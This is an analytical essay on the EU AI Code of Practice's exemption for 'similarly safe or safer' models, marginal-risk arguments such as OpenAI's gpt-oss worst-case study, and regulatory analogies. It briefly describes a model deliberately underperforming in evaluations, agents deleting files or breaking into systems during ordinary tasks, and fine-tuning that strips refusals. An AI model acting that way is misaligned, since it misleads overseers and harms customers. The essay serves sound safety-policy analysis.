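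Lower scores are better here, because the benchmarks measure what a model can do. One benchmark might measure the share of questions about handling viruses that the model answers correctly. The official text doesn't define the benchmarks this precisely, but it allows "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially raise the risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the drafters, has fuller wording, in which the benchmarks measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. Zacherl asks readers to treat any departure from the official text as a mistake, but the extra words probably reflect what the drafters meant.

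DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o would not have satisfied the benchmark condition. A tie on unsafe-response rates is evidence about two models' tendencies and safety measures, which belong under the last condition, and it can't make up for a higher virology score.

### How much error is negligible?

The Code gives no figure for a negligible margin of error, but some tolerance is necessary. If two models are equally capable, chance will put the new model ahead on a benchmark about half the time. It would finish level or behind on each of five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time, so with no tolerance, nearly every model that is truly equal to its reference model would fail.

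Tolerance is dangerous when the tests are small, though. Suppose the reference model gets 60% of 200 virology questions right and the new model gets 58%. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +8 points. The new model scores lower and seems to pass, but it could be several points more capable. Showing with 80% power that an equally capable model is not ahead by more than 2 points takes about 7,400 questions per model, or about 2,200 if both models answer the same questions and their results differ on 14% of them. Specialist tests of dangerous knowledge are rarely that large.

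Developers also have to allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". A sensible way to do this would be to ask whether an increase as large as the top of the interval, 8 points in the example, would matter. That is a non-inferiority test applied to capability. Samwald and colleagues don't prescribe this test, but they list large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, so the AI Office would have grounds to object to a comparison based on 200 questions.

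Careless testing helps the developer because it lowers the model's scores. A model that refuses half the questions, or runs without the tools it would normally have, will look less dangerous than it is. The Code therefore requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to minimise the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. These requirements also apply to the comparison benchmarks.

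Comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol could plausibly justify releasing GPT-6 Luna as far as biological risk is concerned, because Luna scored lower than Sol on every biology test at the level where OpenAI compared them. Sol could not have served as the reference for GPT-6 Astra on cyberattacks, however similar their safety scores, because Astra is much better at hacking.

### What the status is worth

For a developer, the main benefits are less outside scrutiny and less publishing:

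| Duty under the Code | Usual rule | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators | Required, unless a proper search finds nobody qualified | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safety measures | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
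| Public summary of the model's safety report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer still has to run its own evaluations, take suitable safety measures and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a written justification of both the reference model and the comparison. However, if the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to justify the comparison. The AI Office might first see that justification three weeks after the public has started using the model.

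A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference or complete the checks it skipped. That is a long time for a widely used model to go without outside testing when its reference has a known problem.

A separate clause in the Code exempts a model from the usual requirement to protect its weights from theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable model can come from any company, and it doesn't have to be safe. The exemption is reasonable as far as theft goes, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

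### Why a rival's model rarely qualifies

The Code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models. It extends that assumption to another developer's model only if the first developer has all the information it would need to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the weights. A rival's closed model therefore doesn't qualify unless the rival shares its weights and extensive documentation, which competitors have little reason to do. An open-weight model is more likely to qualify, but weights alone don't reveal the training data or everything else that an assessment needs. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, likewise explains that developers typically have the necessary information only for their own models, or potentially for open ones.

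*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a favourable talk by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes the case the clause was meant for. A company trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If it shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safety measures to the other two, it can put most of its effort into Opus. This is a good use of scarce evaluators, provided that the smaller models are weaker at everything relevant, which might not be true of a small model with extra training in coding.

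Critics have focused on secrecy. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that developers have to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, which greatly limits public scrutiny. The Code is a little stricter than that, because the comparison must be with a qualifying reference model, not just any model on the market. But the objection still holds when a comparison meets that requirement, because outsiders would have no summary to help them check the claim.

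In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, Torchio and Goodger (2025) wrote that the exemption from outside testing "may cause concern". They also expected companies to want to set new releases apart from old ones, which may make outside assessment the norm anyway. This seems right for flagship models, since a company can't easily advertise a breakthrough while telling the regulator that nothing has changed. It is less convincing for cheaper versions, which companies promote as nearly as good as the flagship.

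There is some evidence that leading developers use outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. The institute's earlier page, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), describes the exemption as applying to a model "already proven comparably safe". That wording overstates what the rule requires, because the developer makes the case itself and nobody has to approve it before release.

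Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has relied on the clause, because developers send their justification to the AI Office and the status removes their duty to publish a summary. Campos, CSET, and Torchio and Goodger all wrote within about ten weeks of the Code's publication, and none of them names a company that had used the clause. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, offers developers a template safety framework with a section on similarly safe or safer models.

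### OpenAI's case for gpt-oss

Outside the EU's rule, developers more often compare their models with rivals' by arguing that a release adds little marginal risk. In its simplest form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

A dangerous model can still have a marginal risk near zero if people who would misuse it can already get something just as useful. This argument for release applies most naturally to open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them or add filters later. OpenAI made an unusually careful version of the argument when it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025.

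Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so the released version's refusal rate is a poor guide to misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

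The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and found that it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 with its refusals removed.

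| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| ProtocolQA | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Within chance variation of all three | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Significantly better than the competitors | Worse |
| Tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser | About level |

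Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a second reason for the release. The company's internal safety group judged that even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If gpt-oss had reached that level, pointing to similar open models would have been a much weaker defence.

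The researchers didn't retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. This biases the comparison against gpt-oss, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. If the researchers had retrained R1-0528 with the same care, the gap of 3 to 5 points might have shrunk or disappeared.

Other limitations are less favourable to OpenAI. The study set no margin in advance, so "small" and "substantially" had no fixed meaning before the results came in. gpt-oss was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark the study introduced. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work, and nobody knows how much higher a model must score on such a test before it can help a novice do something that was previously out of reach.

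The conclusion also depends on how the existing models' scores are combined. OpenAI wrote that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss, but it wasn't always the same model. An attacker can switch between models, so the best existing score on each test is a fair baseline for separate tasks. It is less fair for a long project that needs all of those skills together, because one model that is good at everything may be more useful than several specialized models.

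It is unclear whether gpt-oss would meet the EU's conditions. This is only an exercise, since OpenAI probably used too little computing power in training for the safety chapter to apply. With o3 as the reference, gpt-oss roughly passes on biology scores, although it beat o3 by one point on one test. But OpenAI could filter and monitor o3, and nobody can do that for a private copy of gpt-oss, a difference that could raise the risk. With DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the reference, both models have public weights, but gpt-oss scores 3 to 5 points higher. Its status would depend on whether that increase is minor and whether OpenAI knew enough about R1-0528.

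### When a rival releases something riskier

Some developers have reserved the right to lower their standards if a competitor does so first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published policies for managing severe risks by December 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would remain more protective than the other developer.

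Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025. If another company passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Meta built the comparison into its highest risk level, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Developers revise these documents often, so their current policies may differ from the 2025 wording.

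OpenAI's promise to remain more protective is an important limit, because if two companies both keep it, neither can justify lowering its safeguards to match the other's. But nothing obliges a company to keep the promise, and the company itself would judge whether its rival's safeguards were comparable. Outsiders have had trouble making such judgments even after months of testing, as the arguments over R1 showed.

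### When an equal model still adds harm

The marginal-risk argument assumes that people who misuse the new model would otherwise have misused the old one just as effectively. Suppose 1,000 people are trying to do something dangerous with an existing model and each has a 1% chance of success, so we expect 10 successes. If an equally capable model appears and some of them switch to it, we still expect 10. But if the new model is cheaper or easier to run and attracts another 200 people, we expect 12, even though it is no more capable than the old one.

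A new model that is exactly as safe as the others can also add risk, because it gives attackers another chance. Suppose each available model has a 10% chance of complying with a particular dangerous request, and someone refused by one model tries the next. If the models' refusals are independent, the request succeeds 10% of the time with one model, 19% with two and 41% with five. Real refusals are probably correlated, since companies train their models to refuse many of the same things, so the true increase would be smaller.

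The argument is even weaker for harms that no attacker intends. If an agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into an outside system while doing an ordinary task, the existence of equally unsafe agents elsewhere doesn't undo the damage. The release adds no harm only if every customer would otherwise have used one of those agents for the same work. That is unlikely, because a company launching a new agent usually hopes to attract new customers and new uses.

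Defenders of a release can fairly argue that if an equal model is already available, withholding the new one would barely slow a determined attacker and would deny its benefits to researchers and small businesses. This argument is persuasive when the existing model is open-weight, because its developer can't take it back, and when independent tests show that it is just as useful as the new one for causing the harm in question.

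Matching an existing model is a much weaker justification for a release when that model is a hosted service. Its developer could later fix it, add filters or withdraw it, but those steps would do less good if another company had released an equivalent. The second release might therefore add almost no risk on the day it comes out, but a lot once the first developer tries to correct the problem.

The reply also works for each company separately but fails for all of them together. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models ready to publish, and any one of these models would give attackers what they need. Once the first company publishes, each of the other four can truthfully say that its release adds little. Before that, each can say that someone else is about to publish. All five could go ahead with a plausible excuse, although none of the harm would have happened if they had all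 waited. A government could impose the same limit on all five, which is probably why Anthropic's clause included lobbying for regulation.

None of these replies shows that the existing model was acceptable. If it wasn't, matching it is evidence that the new model is unacceptable too. A developer can avoid this problem by arguing that its model is acceptable in absolute terms as well as relative to the existing one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

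### Ten small steps

Safety can decline substantially over a series of releases even if each model is correctly described as about as safe as the one before. If the rate of unsafe answers rises by a relative 5% with each release, it will be 63% higher after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and more than double after 15. A starting rate of 2% would reach about 3.3% after ten releases. If each release is instead allowed to be 1 percentage point worse than the last, the rate could rise from 2% to 12% over the same ten releases.

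A single release can show a rise that large. GPT-5.6 Sol's unsafe-response rate on extremism was about two-thirds higher than its predecessor's, and OpenAI still counted the two as comparable. Chance may explain that gap, but a developer that used the same rule at every release could end up with a much less safe model without ever reporting a decline.

Bigger tests don't solve this. They stop a developer from passing off a large decline as a small one, but they also make it easier to prove that a 0.9-point decline is within a 1-point margin, and to do so again at the next release.

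A better remedy is to compare each model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If each release may be 5% worse than the last, the tenth could be 63% worse than the original, but a fixed reference can limit the total decline to 5%. The reference will become too lenient if models improve, so the developer should replace it whenever a release is clearly safer, and never with a less safe one. Keeping an old model available for testing costs little, but keeping the tests useful is harder because a benchmark that was difficult for the original may be too easy ten releases later.

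The EU's rule seems to have some protection of this kind. When a reference model loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the newer model. This implies that a model with the exemption hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't serve as the reference for the next one. On this reading, the Code allows only one exempted model in a row before someone has to complete the full assessment again. But the full assessment measures a model against limits that its own developer sets, so it could still miss a slow decline in safety that stays within those limits.

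The marginal-risk argument doesn't prevent small increases in risk from adding up. The retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. If four more developers each released an open model that scored 4 points higher than the last and called the increase small, the final model would score 16 points higher than gpt-oss. One of these models might give a novice enough help to build a weapon, even though each developer had made only a small contribution.

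### Medical devices, drugs and railways

Other industries have had longer to find the problems with such rules. In the United States, most medium-risk medical devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety. Manufacturers usually do not have to run a clinical trial. Devices on sale before the law took effect in 1976 could be used for comparison without having passed a modern safety review, much as AI models from before July 2025 can under the Code.

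A new device can be cleared as equivalent to one that was itself cleared as equivalent to another, and so on. In 2013 the medical researchers Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of the ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal joint surfaces, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Its manufacturer, DePuy, had recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. A committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the procedure couldn't test safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. Supporters of the procedure point out that it gets useful improvements to patients quickly and that most cleared devices cause no serious trouble. Their points can be true even if the committee was right, since most new devices are minor variations on good ones.

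Drug regulators call the same drift "biocreep". In the earlier example of heart-attack drugs, reteplase could lose up to 1.05 points of streptokinase's 2.6-point benefit. If a third drug could be worse than reteplase by the same amount, and a fourth worse than the third by that amount again, the total loss could reach 3.15 points. The fourth drug might then be worse than no treatment, despite three successful trials. To guard against this, regulators expect companies to compare a new drug with a well-proven treatment, preferably the best available.

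French railway engineers have a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The word "overall" permits trade-offs, so a new metro line could have slightly riskier doors if its signalling were much safer. The EU's risk-by-risk approach to AI is better on this point because it doesn't allow such trade-offs between different kinds of harm.

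EU railway law is stricter than the AI Code about what can serve as a reference. An engineer may use an existing system as a reference only if it has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, has similar functions and operates in similar conditions. The Code's closest requirement is that there be no reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and a developer can meet it by not knowing of any such grounds. If the Code used the railway wording, a developer that wanted to use o3 or R1 as a reference would first have to show that the model could pass a full assessment now.
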